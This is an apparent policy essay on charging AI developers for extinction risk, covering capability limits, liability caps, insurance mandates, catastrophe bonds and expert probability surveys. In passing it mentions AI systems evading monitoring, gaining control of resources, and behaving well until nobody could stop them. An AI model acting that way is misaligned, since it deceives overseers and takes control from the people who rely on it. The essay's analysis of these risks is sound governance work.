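One of Faivre and Cen's objections applies only to prices, which is that a company may treat the payment as moral permission to carry on. They find this especially worrying when the harm is irreversible, and they give unsafe AI development as an example. However, taxes have a political advantage in the United States, because Congress can pass them by a simple majority through its budget procedure, while most other laws need a larger majority in the Senate to overcome a filibuster. Tax authorities also already have auditors and records, whereas an AI licensing office would have to start from nothing.

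### The proposal for limits on capability

In late 2026, developers themselves began to discuss a quantity limit. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November), the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) reports that developers would have to show that their safeguards worked before crossing each limit. The limits could loosen as safety techniques improved and people became more capable.

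Any limit has to be set in some unit, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of its training. Lower perplexity means better predictions, and researchers also express the same quantity as pretraining loss. One commenter quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) doubted that perplexity was exactly the right measure but thought it much better than computing power, because developers keep finding ways to get more from the same amount of computation.

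In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's loss figures. He welcomed the idea of shared measures but saw drawbacks in basing a limit on loss. Loss does not measure what a model learns in the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, which teaches it to solve problems and write code. Developers could also change the figure by adjusting how they train or test a model. And a limit on loss would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous.

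Figures from Kaplan's article in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) illustrate the first drawback. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a loss of about 0.876 and scored 137 on a general capability index, while its o3 had a higher loss, about 0.902, yet scored 149. A limit that barred losses below 0.90 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. Each company also measures loss on its own code, so OpenAI's and Anthropic's figures are not directly comparable.

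Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much progress would continue under a limit on perplexity. Among models that anyone can download, those with the same perplexity have improved about half as fast as the best models overall (plausible range 35% to 75%). If the same were true of the leading companies' models, the limit would at most halve the pace of progress. Ivanov was unsure whether it would be, particularly since developers under the limit would put all their effort into other ways of improving their models.

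In Weitzman's analysis, the main advantage of a quota is certainty about the amount. A limit on perplexity would give less certainty about danger than about perplexity itself. Kaplan would combine several measures, including general capability, the ability to evade monitoring and the extent to which AI speeds up AI research. That would be harder to game, though developers would have to agree on more numbers. A charge based on perplexity would fail in the same way as a limit, because developers would switch to whatever perplexity didn't measure.

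But the limit has a practical advantage, because rival companies can negotiate over it without agreeing on the probability of extinction or putting a price on human life. Nobody can calculate a full risk charge without both numbers. The companies would still need some idea of the danger to set the limit, but they could start with a cautious one and revise it.

### What a price would still add

Once a developer has a licence, it has no financial reason to reduce its risk further. If the limit is 1 in 50,000, a licensed developer that reduces its risk from 1 in 64,000 to 1 in 128,000 saves nothing, whereas under a full risk charge for US lives it would save about $27 billion a year. This incentive is the clearest advantage of a charge, but developers benefit from it only when they can afford to operate.

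A charge also shows how far a developer is from acceptable risk, because officials have to estimate the risk to set the charge. If Anthropic owed $3.4 trillion, its investors could work out how much safer it had to become before it could pay. A refused licence would show only that the company had failed. A licensing office could give investors the same information by publishing its risk estimate with the refusal, but it could also refuse a licence without making an estimate.

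Weil's defence of liability, made on the podcast AXRP, also applies to charges. Officials who write detailed rules may require precautions that are not worth their cost, or overlook ones that would have prevented a disaster. A charge leaves that choice to the companies, which have most of the expertise. Weil is also wary of leaving the decision to a government that can only answer yes or no. The argument about expertise is a good one against prescribing particular techniques, but it is weaker against a licence that sets a maximum probability of disaster, as nuclear regulators' safety goals do, because such a licence also leaves the method to the developer.

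A government could use both a rule and a charge. Weitzman compared a single price with a single quota because they are simple and familiar, and said there was no reason in principle to exclude mixed schemes such as a price with two tiers. A regulator might forbid models whose annual probability of causing extinction is above 1 in 50,000 and charge for the risk from the rest. A developer at 1 in 100,000 would owe $34 billion, half of Anthropic's revenue, and would save money with each further reduction in risk. Developers above the limit would be excluded, as they would be under the charge alone. A government would have to cap the charge to keep them in business while making them pay for some of the risk.

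## The view that the charge should stay within developers' means

A charge that puts a developer out of business raises no money from it and can no longer influence how carefully it works. Several lawyers and insurance specialists would rather keep developers in business and make them pay for as much of the risk as they can afford. Their proposals mostly concern the insurable layer, the losses small enough for insurers, investors or an industry pool to pay after the event. Many borrow from American nuclear power, where plant owners have paid for part of their accident risk since 1957.

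### The nuclear model

American utilities at first mostly refused to build nuclear plants because they could not buy affordable insurance. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act, which makes plant owners carry insurance and limits what they can owe for an accident. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) describes two layers of cover. Each plant site buys $500 million of private insurance. If an accident does more damage than that, the owners of all large reactors must contribute up to about $158 million per reactor. With 95 reactors, this could raise about $15 billion, and a 5% surcharge could bring the total from both layers to about $16.3 billion for one accident.

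The act caps what the industry can owe. Congress would decide whether to pay victims anything more, and the act does not specify where that money would come from. In exchange for the cap, owners accept all liability for harm to the public and give up most of their legal defences after a severe release of radioactivity.

The arrangement costs owners little in an ordinary year. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, the average premium for a site with one reactor was about $1.1 million in 2025, or 0.2% of the cover. Owners pay nothing into the pool unless an accident exceeds the first layer, and none has. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, the costliest case so far, led to payments of about $71 million. Even after a disaster, an owner would pay at most $24.7 million per reactor a year, so victims might wait more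 than six years for the full amount.

The owner of the reactor that failed would pay no more into the pool than any other owner, so the pool gives owners as much reason to worry about other people's reactors as about their own. The first layer does more to reward care at a particular plant. Trout describes how American Nuclear Insurers, the consortium that sells this cover, employs nuclear engineers to inspect plants and can add a surcharge to a plant's premium based on what they find.

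Critics call the limit on liability a subsidy, because reactor owners don't pay for damage above it. The Congressional Research Service compares the limit with the 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan, where three reactors released radioactivity and caused more than $90 billion in damage to the public. For a similar accident at three American reactors, the limit would be $47.8 billion, leaving victims or taxpayers with more than $42 billion. Supporters reply that victims would receive money more surely, and perhaps sooner, than through ordinary lawsuits. Both sides can be right, since a law can help victims after an accident and still make nuclear power look cheaper than it is.

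The size of the subsidy depends on how likely the accident is. If it had a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening at a site each year, the uncovered $42 billion would be an expected loss of about $420,000 a year, less than a third of the average site's premium. For extinction, nearly the whole loss would be uncovered, because a limit of $16.3 billion is about one part in 200,000 of the $3.4 quadrillion loss for US lives.

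### Insurance and bonds for AI

*Reinsuring AI* (Stetler, 2025) proposes the closest copy of the nuclear scheme. Frontier developers would have to buy private liability insurance, an industry pool would cover recurring smaller losses, and the federal government would reinsure the rare, very large ones. The nuclear pool, by contrast, covers only accidents too large for the first layer.

Trout argues that a badly designed insurance mandate would achieve almost nothing. If many companies had to carry, say, $100 million of cover for all sorts of harm, insurers would wait for claims instead of studying the technology, and they would exclude catastrophes wherever the law let them. The largest developers would satisfy the mandate through captives, which are subsidiaries that insure only their parent company and have little reason to restrain it.

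Trout therefore proposes requiring each leading developer to carry at least $2 billion of cover only for catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude, such as biological attacks or the failure of critical infrastructure. The insurer would have to be financially strong, and the developer could not own it. Insurers told Trout they might sell a few hundred million dollars of such cover for 6–10% of the amount insured. At that rate, $2 billion of cover would cost $120–200 million a year, or at most 0.3% of Anthropic's $68 billion revenue. Each dollar of cover would cost 27 to 45 times what the owner of a single reactor pays.

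Trout expects insurers to refuse to provide cover much above $500 million. The government could then encourage developers to form a mutual, an insurance company that its customers own. It could threaten to force insurers into a joint scheme at higher prices if the developers did not form one. A mutual would return any surplus to its members and could borrow their engineers, who know the technology better than insurers do.

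In *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (2026), Dattani, Trout and Rune Kvist develop the idea of a mutual further. Their mutual would enforce safety standards, have members review one another's incidents and pool their money for safety research. They doubt that courts can do this, because most lawsuits end in settlements that lawyers negotiate without an expert investigation of what went wrong. In *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, they point to the Philadelphia Contributionship, a mutual that Benjamin Franklin founded in 1752, when the city's closely packed wooden houses kept burning down. The mutual encouraged people to build in brick and improved firefighters' equipment.

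Members of a mutual have reason to care about each other's behaviour because a claim against one of them uses everyone's money. But while Philadelphia had many houses to insure, a mutual of frontier developers might have only five members, and one large claim could exhaust it. If the members trained their models in similar ways, the same flaw might also produce several claims at once.

Investors could supply some of the money instead. In *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (AI Frontiers, 2026), Weil and Reti propose catastrophe bonds, which insurers already use for hurricanes and earthquakes. Investors put money into a separate fund, and the developer pays them a yearly return. If a specified disaster happens, the fund pays for the damage and the investors lose some or all of their money. The trigger could be a court's award of damages, which is accurate but slow, or something measurable,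 such as an AI system gaining control of more than a set amount of resources, which is faster but harder to define well.

Reti and Weil assume that investors would expect to lose 2% of the fund a year on average and would want to earn four to six times that on top, because nobody knows the true risk. Developers would together pay 10–14% of the fund each year. If five developers paid about $10 million each, the $50 million would support a fund of $350–500 million. Part of each developer's payment would depend on an index of its safety practices, so a safer developer would pay less.

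This is well within developers' means, but it is very little cover, since $500 million would compensate for 50 deaths at $10 million each. Reti and Weil think regulation and growing confidence could expand the market to $3–5 billion within years. They add that if the bonds failed to sell at plausible prices, that would suggest investors think the risk is higher than developers or regulators assumed. But investors might simply dislike an asset that loses its value just as AI shares are falling.

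### Paying through the courts

Two other proposals would collect from developers only after harm had occurred. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, would make the rest of the industry pay whatever the developer responsible for the harm could not. The idea comes from state funds that pay an insolvent insurer's customers with contributions from the remaining insurers. If a developer with $25 billion caused $125 billion of damage, about the cost of Hurricane Katrina, the other developers would owe the remaining $100 billion. One that accounted for 30% of their combined risk would owe $30 billion.

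Developers might take more risks if rivals would pay for part of the damage. Friedman's simplest answer is to make the responsible developer spend everything it has before its rivals pay. That developer would then be no better off than it is today, when victims bear the losses it cannot pay. Rivals who might have to pay would also have a reason to monitor it and share safety tools with it.

The proposal's weak point is how it divides the charge among developers. Friedman suggests a formula based on computing power, parameter count and AI revenue. Like a fee on computing power alone, this would not reward a developer for making a model safer. Elsewhere in the proposal, Friedman says new designs may become dangerous at smaller sizes, which would make the formula less accurate over time.

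Developers also could not cover the largest disasters by sharing liability. Friedman cites an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion. Anthropic's market value of $1.6 trillion and OpenAI's $1.25 trillion valuation together come to less than a fifth of that, and both would presumably collapse after a disaster on that scale.

Weil's punitive damages for near misses go further, because developers would pay for a larger disaster that did not happen. In the drug-trial example, the total award is about $2 billion, or 3% of Anthropic's yearly revenue. The developer could afford that because Weil imagined a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. If the jury had found a 0.2% chance of extinction, the punitive damages for US lives alone would be $6.8 trillion, more than four times what Anthropic was worth in November 2026. The developer could not pay, which is the problem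 Weil wanted to avoid. A court would have to reduce the award, and the developer would then pay for only part of the risk.

| Proposal | What a leading developer would pay | When |
|---|---|---|
| Trout's mandate | $120–200 million for $2 billion of cover, at 6–10% | Every year |
| Mutual insurer | Premiums, minus any surplus the mutual returns | Every year |
| Catastrophe bonds | About $10 million | Every year |
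| Shared residual liability | A share of what the responsible developer cannot pay | After another developer's catastrophe |
| Punitive damages | About $2 billion in Weil's example | After a near miss |

### The Trump administration's position

Both of the courtroom proposals assume that courts will hold developers liable in the first place. The Trump administration says that they should. In September 2026 the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told a House committee that the best guarantee of safety was that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate", as Wright (2026), in *Don’t Give AI Companies What They Want, U.S. Treasury Secretary Tells Lawmakers*, reported. A week later, Pringle (2026), in *If AI is going to destroy humanity*, reported that Bessent had ruled out making the government a "liability shield" for AI companies. Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks also prefers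 product liability to a system of official approvals, according to Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. (The European Union's own strict product liability rules take effect on 9 December 2026.)

Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, described the policy in October as relying on existing law instead of new rules. Trump had said the Justice Department should intervene if models got out of hand. On 9 October, in response to a breach that Anthropic had disclosed, the administration's AI task force warned developers to report incidents immediately and repair any harm, but it did not specify the penalty for failing to do so.

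Legal experts told Eastland that existing law may be too weak for this. Courts have few precedents on how careful a developer must be, or how to divide responsibility between the company that built an AI agent and the customer who gave it instructions. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, reported that Congress was drafting bills on the subject.

Bessent's refusal of a liability shield would presumably rule out a cap like the one in the Price-Anderson Act. But even without a cap, an AI developer's victims could collect only what its assets and any insurance it had chosen to buy would cover. Victims of a nuclear accident, by contrast, can count on compulsory insurance and a pool funded by other plant owners.

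### Capping the charge or scaling it

None of these schemes charges developers for extinction itself. A government could do that with a reduced version of the full risk charge, and how it reduces the charge matters a great deal.

If Anthropic lowered its annual probability of causing extinction from 0.1% to 0.05%, its full risk charge for US lives would fall from $3.4 trillion to $1.7 trillion, but the company could not afford either amount.

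One way to make the charge affordable is to cap it. With a cap of K dollars, the developer pays the full charge or K, whichever is smaller:

C = min(p × L, K)

If the cap is $6.8 billion, a tenth of Anthropic's revenue, Anthropic pays $6.8 billion both before and after the improvement, so the improvement saves it nothing.

The other way is to multiply the whole charge by some fraction, s:

C = s × p × L

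If s is one thousandth, Anthropic pays $3.4 billion a year at the higher risk and $1.7 billion at the lower one, so halving the risk saves it $1.7 billion a year. It will therefore halve the risk if doing so costs $1 billion a year, whereas a binding cap would give it no financial incentive to reduce the risk. But the incentive under the scaled charge is only a thousandth of its proper strength, so if halving the risk costs $2 billion, Anthropic will not do it, even though the public would gain $1.7 trillion.

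Trout makes a similar criticism of the Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund, which the United States funds with a tax on each barrel of oil. The money helps compensate victims, but a careful company pays the same per barrel as a careless one, so the tax does nothing to prevent spills. Likewise, a developer paying a capped charge owes the same amount however careful it is, as long as the cap binds.

The cap stops binding when the risk is low enough, and then the comparison turns round.

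| Annual probability | Full charge | Charge with a $6.8 billion cap | Charge scaled to one thousandth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | $3.4 trillion | $6.8 billion | $3.4 billion |
| 1 in 2,000 | $1.7 trillion | $6.8 billion | $1.7 billion |
| 1 in 50,000 | $68 billion | $6.8 billion | $68 million |
| 1 in 500,000 | $6.8 billion | $6.8 billion | $6.8 million |
| 1 in 1 million | $3.4 billion | $3.4 billion | $3.4 million |

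When the risk is below 1 in 500,000, the capped charge makes a developer pay for all of its risk and gives it the full incentive to reduce that risk, while the scaled charge is trivial. A government could combine the two by charging the full rate for the first 1 in 500,000 of risk and a thousandth of that rate for anything above it. Anthropic would then owe $10.2 billion at a risk of 0.1% and $8.5 billion at 0.05%, so halving the risk would again save it $1.7 billion. But $10.2 billion would take about all of its adjusted operating profit.

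When the risk is high, no charge a developer can afford comes close to giving it the full incentive to become safer. If the developer never pays more than $6.8 billion, becoming safer can save it at most that amount, whatever formula officials use. To give it the full $1.7 trillion incentive for halving the risk, the government would have to charge it more than it owns or pay it an enormous reward.

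A limit on liability, as in the Price-Anderson Act, is different from a cap on the yearly charge. If an insurer would pay out at most $2 billion, halving the probability of a disaster still halves the fair premium. In this respect the limit works like scaling, since charging a developer for only $3.4 trillion of a $3.4 quadrillion loss is the same as charging it a thousandth of the full amount. But the limit removes the incentive to reduce damage beyond that limit. Trout thinks this matters little if the limit is high, because raising it further would hardly change what developers and their insurers do. That is more plausible for a limit of $20 billion against a loss of $50 billion than for the same limit against extinction.

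### Who bears the rest of the risk

Whether the charge is capped or scaled, the public bears most of the risk without payment. At a risk of 0.1% a year, the developer would pay $20 for each person in the United States under the cap and $10 under the scaled charge, instead of the full $10,000. Soares regards uncovered risk as theft, so in his view either charge would permit theft in exchange for partial payment.

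An affordable charge also lets a developer keep operating even if its work isn't worth the danger. At a risk of 0.1% a year, Anthropic's work would not be worth it, even on the generous estimate based on Nordhaus's figure. A concession to a young industry may also be hard to withdraw. Congress has extended the authority to cover new reactors under Price-Anderson five times, most recently to 2065, and the industry still considers the limits on liability essential for building any new reactor in the United States.

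Defenders of a smaller charge can reply that developers currently pay nothing for extinction risk, so a thousandth of the right incentive would be an improvement. This is a fair answer to someone who expects development to continue anyway, but it doesn't justify permitting a risk of 0.1%. It would be better to also forbid any annual probability above 1 in 50,000. The full charge could then never exceed $68 billion, so officials could collect a tenth of it instead of a thousandth, and a stricter limit would let them collect a larger share. At the 1 in 50,000 limit, a developer would pay $6.8 billion and save $3.4 billion by halving its risk.

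Trout offers a different defence, arguing that efforts to prevent insurable catastrophes should also reduce existential risk, to the extent that the two are correlated. Stronger protection against model theft, for example, might prevent both a $2 billion cyberattack and something far worse. The correlation would be weaker if the main danger came from a system that behaved well until nobody could stop it. Insurers would see few claims from such a system and might even offer its developer a discount.

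### Whether insurers can price the risk

The legal scholars Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff raised a more practical objection in 2025. In Trout's account, they use the history of cyber insurance to argue that insurers will struggle to tell safe AI developers from dangerous ones. Insurers would instead base premiums on things that are easy to check, such as a company's size and the industries that use its products. A developer that made its models safer might then pay as much as before, and the insurance would lose most of its value as an incentive.

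Trout accepts that this will be difficult but replies that a government agency would face the same problem, since most of the experts work for developers. Insurers can also insist on particular precautions, as cyber insurers do when they require customers to log in with more than a password. Even a crude premium would make developers take some account of future disasters when deciding how much to build and how widely to release it. These points are a better argument for compulsory insurance than for the idea that premiums will steer developers towards the right precautions.

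The record on nuclear power is more encouraging. A 1981 study inferred from premiums that insurers expected serious damage to a reactor core about once in 400 years of operation, while an official American report had estimated once in 20,000. In 1992 a review of actual incidents found the insurers' figure more accurate. Insurers' ratings of individual plants also agree fairly well with regulators' reports. But reactors are much more alike than AI systems are, and they change slowly.

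Insurers have done worse with dangers they had not thought about. Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, they usually included terrorism in commercial policies at no extra charge. Afterwards, the premium for each dollar of cover at Chicago's O'Hare airport rose more than 275-fold. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) noted that some insurers are now responding to uncertainty about AI by excluding it from their policies.

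The best reason to trust insurers is that they lose money when they are wrong. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* gives the example of American car insurers, who pay the claims when cars hit pedestrians and so fund an institute that tests how well cars avoid them. That reason applies to a $2 billion cyberattack but not to extinction, after which insurers would pay no claims.

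## How likely a catastrophe is and how much of the risk is one developer's

Nobody can calculate the probability of human extinction from past losses, because there are none. In *The economics of human extinction* (2026), a lecture published by the Australian Treasury, the economist and minister Andrew Leigh contrasted extinction with house fires, whose annual probability of about 1 in 300 comes from long records. Estimates for extinction rest only on judgement, and published ones range from nearly zero to 99%. Most also cover many years and all developers together, whereas a full risk charge requires the probability for one developer in one year.

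### What researchers and forecasters predicted

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known survey of AI researchers, conducted in autumn 2023. The 2,778 respondents had recently published in six leading conferences and journals and made up about 15% of those contacted. Some of the respondents answered one of three questions about AI causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

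| Question | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that AI advances cause this | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Chance that human inability to control AI causes this | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Chance that AI advances cause this within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause such an outcome, so the second probability should not be higher than the first. Yet its median was twice as high. Different people answered each question, so no one contradicted themselves, but the answers look more like rough impressions than calculations. A 100-year limit also made no difference to the median.

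The means are much higher than the medians because a minority of respondents gave very high figures. An expected loss depends on the mean, so officials who weighted respondents equally would use the mean of 14.4% and collect about three times as much as they would with the median of 5%.

The questions also combine extinction with disempowerment, in which people permanently lose control over the future but might survive. A charge that values each death at $10 million would be wrong for the disempowerment part of the risk, which can't be separated out using the survey.

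The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament collected separate forecasts for extinction and catastrophe. Superforecasters and specialists predicted the same risks and tried to persuade each other, mostly without success. The superforecasters' median for AI causing extinction by 2100 was 0.38%, the figure used for the $100 billion charge, while the AI specialists' median was 3%. For an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity, the medians were 2.13% for superforecasters and 12% for AI specialists.

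Subtracting one median from the other is crude, but it suggests that superforecasters saw about a 1.75% chance of a disaster that kills at least a tenth of humanity and leaves survivors. In expected deaths, that equals at least a 0.175% chance of extinction. Including these disasters would raise a charge based on the 0.38% by almost half.

It is hard to say which group to believe. Grace and colleagues warn that AI researchers have no special skill at forecasting, and the researchers underestimated how fast AI would progress. They expected AI to take 22 years to prove theorems fit for top mathematics journals, and it took about three. Faster progress probably brings some of the danger forward, which would raise the annual figure.

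The wording of a question can matter more than who answers it. Grace and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which college graduates' estimates of AI's existential risk differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on how the researchers asked. Graduates who first saw the odds of some other rare events gave far lower estimates. A difference that large would reduce a $3.4 trillion charge to about $3.4 million.

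More recent estimates are mostly higher, though they come from individuals or small groups. In September 2026 Anthropic's head of alignment science put the chance that AI kills all humans at more than 10% "within the next decade". Shendruk (2026) objected in *Stop trusting the extinction math* that no data support such numbers, which sound more scientific than they are. The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* quotes Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, as putting the risk of extinction at 10% or more, without specifying a period. Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* that the safety researcher Paul Christiano sees "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term, but Christiano gave no number. Officials could not calculate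 a charge from Nanda's or Christiano's statement.

Estimates are higher still among people who chose to attend a talk on the subject. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean of 50.5% at a Harvard event, before the discussion began, on a question adapted from the first one in Grace's survey. Well-known researchers disagree widely. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts Roman Yampolskiy's 99% with Yann LeCun's view that the probability is effectively zero. Many of the AI experts surveyed for that paper knew little about the core ideas of AI safety, so some of the disagreement may arise because experts have not all considered the same arguments.

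### From a chance over decades to a chance in one year

Let P be the probability of a catastrophe over T years and h the annual probability. If the risk is the same every year, the chance of getting through all T years is (1 − h)^T. That has to equal 1 − P, so

h = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/T)

A 5% risk over 20 years is about 0.26% a year, and a 0.38% risk over 77 years is about 0.005% a year. Dividing the total risk by the number of years gives almost the same answers for small risks but understates large ones. A 99% risk over 20 years is 21% a year, but division gives 5%.

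The annual risk depends as much on the period as on the probability. Grace's first question has no time limit, so its 5% could mean 1 in 390 a year if the risk is spread over 20 years, or 1 in 2,000 if it is spread over a century. Shendruk at one point restates the "next decade" figure as a risk "by 2030", which would raise the annual probability from about 1% to about 2.6%.

The next table converts the main estimates and compares them with Anthropic's break-even probability for US lives, 1 in 50,000. It includes the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate, cited by Leigh, of about a 10% chance of existential catastrophe from AI over the coming century. The last column gives the largest share of the total risk Anthropic could be responsible for and still cover its charge from revenue.

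| Estimate | Outcome | Annual probability | Charge for the whole risk, US lives | Largest share Anthropic could pay for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 0.38% by 2100 | Extinction | 1 in 20,000 | $170 billion | 40% |
| AI specialists in the tournament, 3% by 2100 | Extinction | 1 in 2,500 | $1.3 trillion | 5% |
| AI researchers' median, 5% in 100 years | Extinction or disempowerment | 1 in 2,000 | $1.7 trillion | 4% |
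| Ord, 10% in a century | Existential catastrophe | 1 in 950 | $3.6 trillion | 2% |
| AI researchers' undated median, 5%, if it falls within 20 years | Extinction or disempowerment | 1 in 390 | $8.7 trillion | 0.8% |
| Anthropic's head of alignment science, 10% in a decade | Extinction | 1 in 95 | $36 trillion | 0.2% |

Anthropic could not pay for the whole risk on any of these estimates. The total would have to be below about 0.15% over 77 years, which is closer to LeCun's view. On the superforecasters' estimate, Anthropic could pay for its own share of the risk if that share were no more than 40%. On the other estimates, its share would have to be no more than 5%, and usually much less, even though it is one of the leading developers. If the charge counts all lives, Anthropic could pay on the superforecasters' estimate only if its share were below 2%.

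### One developer's contribution

A developer should pay only for the risk its own decisions add. Suppose five developers, each with Anthropic's revenue, each create an annual risk of 1 in 100,000, for a total of about 1 in 20,000. Each adds $34 billion to the expected loss in US lives and could pay that amount. If the government instead charged each of them for the total, they would still have the right incentive to take care, because any developer that reduced the total would save the full value of the reduction. But each would owe $170 billion, and all five would close even though each could pay for the risk it added.

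Adding the risks up like this assumes that they are independent and small. If two developers each had an independent 50% chance of causing extinction, the total risk would be 75% rather than 100%, because extinction can happen only once. Closing either developer would reduce the total by 25 points, so charging each one for that reduction would cover only two-thirds of the expected loss. At the annual probabilities in the table, the overlap is too small to matter.

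Alternatively, the danger may come only from whichever developer first builds a system powerful enough to cause a catastrophe. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) modelled both possibilities in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*. In their model, when only the first developer can cause a catastrophe, the total risk is an average of the developers' risks, weighted by their chances of being first.

Suppose two developers have equal chances of winning. The careful one would cause a disaster 2% of the time if it won, and the careless one 4%, so the total risk is 3%. The risk falls to 2% if the careless developer closes and rises to 4% if the careful one does. The careful developer therefore reduces the risk by competing, although its own system would still be dangerous. If charges were based on each developer's effect on the total risk, the careful one would receive a subsidy.

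Assigning the risk is also difficult because a model trained in 2026 may be harmless itself but help its developer, or a rival that copies its methods, build a dangerous successor in 2030. A charge for each year's risk would fall on whoever was operating in 2030. Trout's fee falls on the training run, so officials would have to judge how much each run adds to the danger of later ones. The surveys do not help, because their totals include systems nobody has designed yet.

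### When a rival takes over

Developers often argue that if they stopped, someone else would do the same work. Charles Jones described this to Gilson (2026) as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company does what is best for itself and they all end up worse off. Each lab reasons that "whatever happens is going to happen" even if it slows down, and that it may be safer than the others, so it should stay in the race.

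If this is right, a developer's net contribution to the risk is its own risk minus the risk a rival would add because the developer closed. The risk from a dangerous project that the rival would have run anyway is not subtracted.

Suppose a developer has Anthropic's revenue of $68 billion and a 1 in 25,000 chance each year of causing a catastrophe. Its full risk charge for US lives would be $136 billion, so it would close.

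| After the developer closes | Risk the rival adds | Developer's net contribution | Value in US lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody replaces it | None | 1 in 25,000 | $136 billion a year |
| A rival half as risky replaces it | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 50,000 | $68 billion a year |
| An equally risky rival replaces it | 1 in 25,000 | None | Nothing |
| A rival twice as risky replaces it | 1 in 12,500 | Minus 1 in 25,000 | Minus $136 billion a year |

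If an equally risky rival might fill the gap a developer would leave, the developer's net contribution is between zero and its own full risk. If the rival has an even chance of filling the gap, the net contribution is half the developer's own risk.

A rival in the same country owes the charge too. With the same revenue as the first developer, a rival that is equally risky or twice as risky will also close. One that is half as risky can just pay, and the public is safer if it takes over. An equally risky rival could survive only if it earned more than $136 billion, perhaps because it had taken the first developer's customers. The public would then be no safer, though the rival's larger revenue would at least suggest that the work was worth more.

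A foreign rival may pay no charge, so any row of the table is possible. Scher and colleagues estimate that a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. On that estimate, if the replacement were equally risky, the closure would avoid half a year of danger, a one-time reduction in risk of 1 in 50,000, worth $68 billion. If the replacement were twice as risky, the extra danger would cancel that reduction within another six months and continue afterwards. A government could charge foreign developers for access to its market, but that would not reach a company that sold only at home or worked for its own military.

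A charge may also change how carefully the remaining developers work. In Jensen and colleagues' model, each developer divides its computing power between safety and performance. Making computing more expensive for everyone, as a fee on training would, improves safety only if the difficulty of keeping systems safe rises fast enough with their performance. When safety and performance both grow with the square root of the computing power used for them, a 1% gain in performance has to reduce safety by more than 1%. Otherwise the higher price makes disaster more likely. A large enough subsidy for a single developer makes disaster very unlikely, because that developer is so far ahead that it can concentrate on safety. However, the number of developers in the model is fixed, so it doesn't cover what happens when a charge forces one to close.

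The obvious objection to the replacement argument is that it excuses every developer. If the other four would fully replace any one of the five developers in the earlier example, each has a net contribution of zero, and together they would owe nothing while imposing a risk of 1 in 20,000 on everybody. American courts have faced a similar problem when two fires merged and burned down a house that either would have destroyed alone. They have generally held each person who started a fire liable, because otherwise neither would be.

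The argument also depends on who is deciding. A developer considering whether to stop has to take its rivals' behaviour as given, but a government that charges all of them does not. Within its own territory, the government should charge each developer for the risk it creates, without a discount for rivals that would replace it if the same charge did not stop them. The discount makes more sense for rivals beyond the government's reach. Even then, officials should be wary of a developer's own account of the risk it adds. Every lab can say that it is safer than the others, but they cannot all be right, and a leading developer may speed up its rivals by showing them what works.

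### Paying experts to be honest

Developers know the most about their own models, but they want the risk estimate to be low. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, therefore proposes setting the fee through a survey in which independent experts greatly outnumber developers and everyone is paid to answer honestly.

Officials might run the survey every year, asking how likely a model trained with a given amount of computing power would be to cause a particular disaster within a set time. A developer that skipped the survey could not train a frontier model until the next one. Officials could not pay people for accurate estimates because, as with a bet on extinction, nobody would be alive to collect. Trout therefore relies on the Bayesian Truth Serum, a method Drazen Prelec published in 2004.

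Each expert gives an answer and also predicts how everyone else will answer. An answer earns more if it turns out to be more common than people predicted. Its score is

ln(x / y)

where x is the share of experts who gave the answer and y is the average share that they predicted (a geometric average, which multiplies the predictions together instead of adding them). A separate payment rewards accurate predictions.

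Suppose experts are asked whether a model's annual risk is above 1 in 50,000. Those who think the risk is above that level expect 40% of their colleagues to agree, while the others expect only 20% to say "above". If 40% do say "above", that answer scores 0.42, because the average prediction for it was about 26%. The other answer scores −0.17, because 60% gave it and the average prediction was about 71%. The minority answer scores higher because more experts gave it than predicted.

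The method works because people tend to treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. An expert who believes the risk is above the line expects that answer to be more common than experts predict on average, and so expects to earn the most by giving it. The same reasoning applies to an expert who believes the risk is below the line. Each expert therefore does best by answering honestly, provided that they expect most others to be honest and have no other reason to lie.

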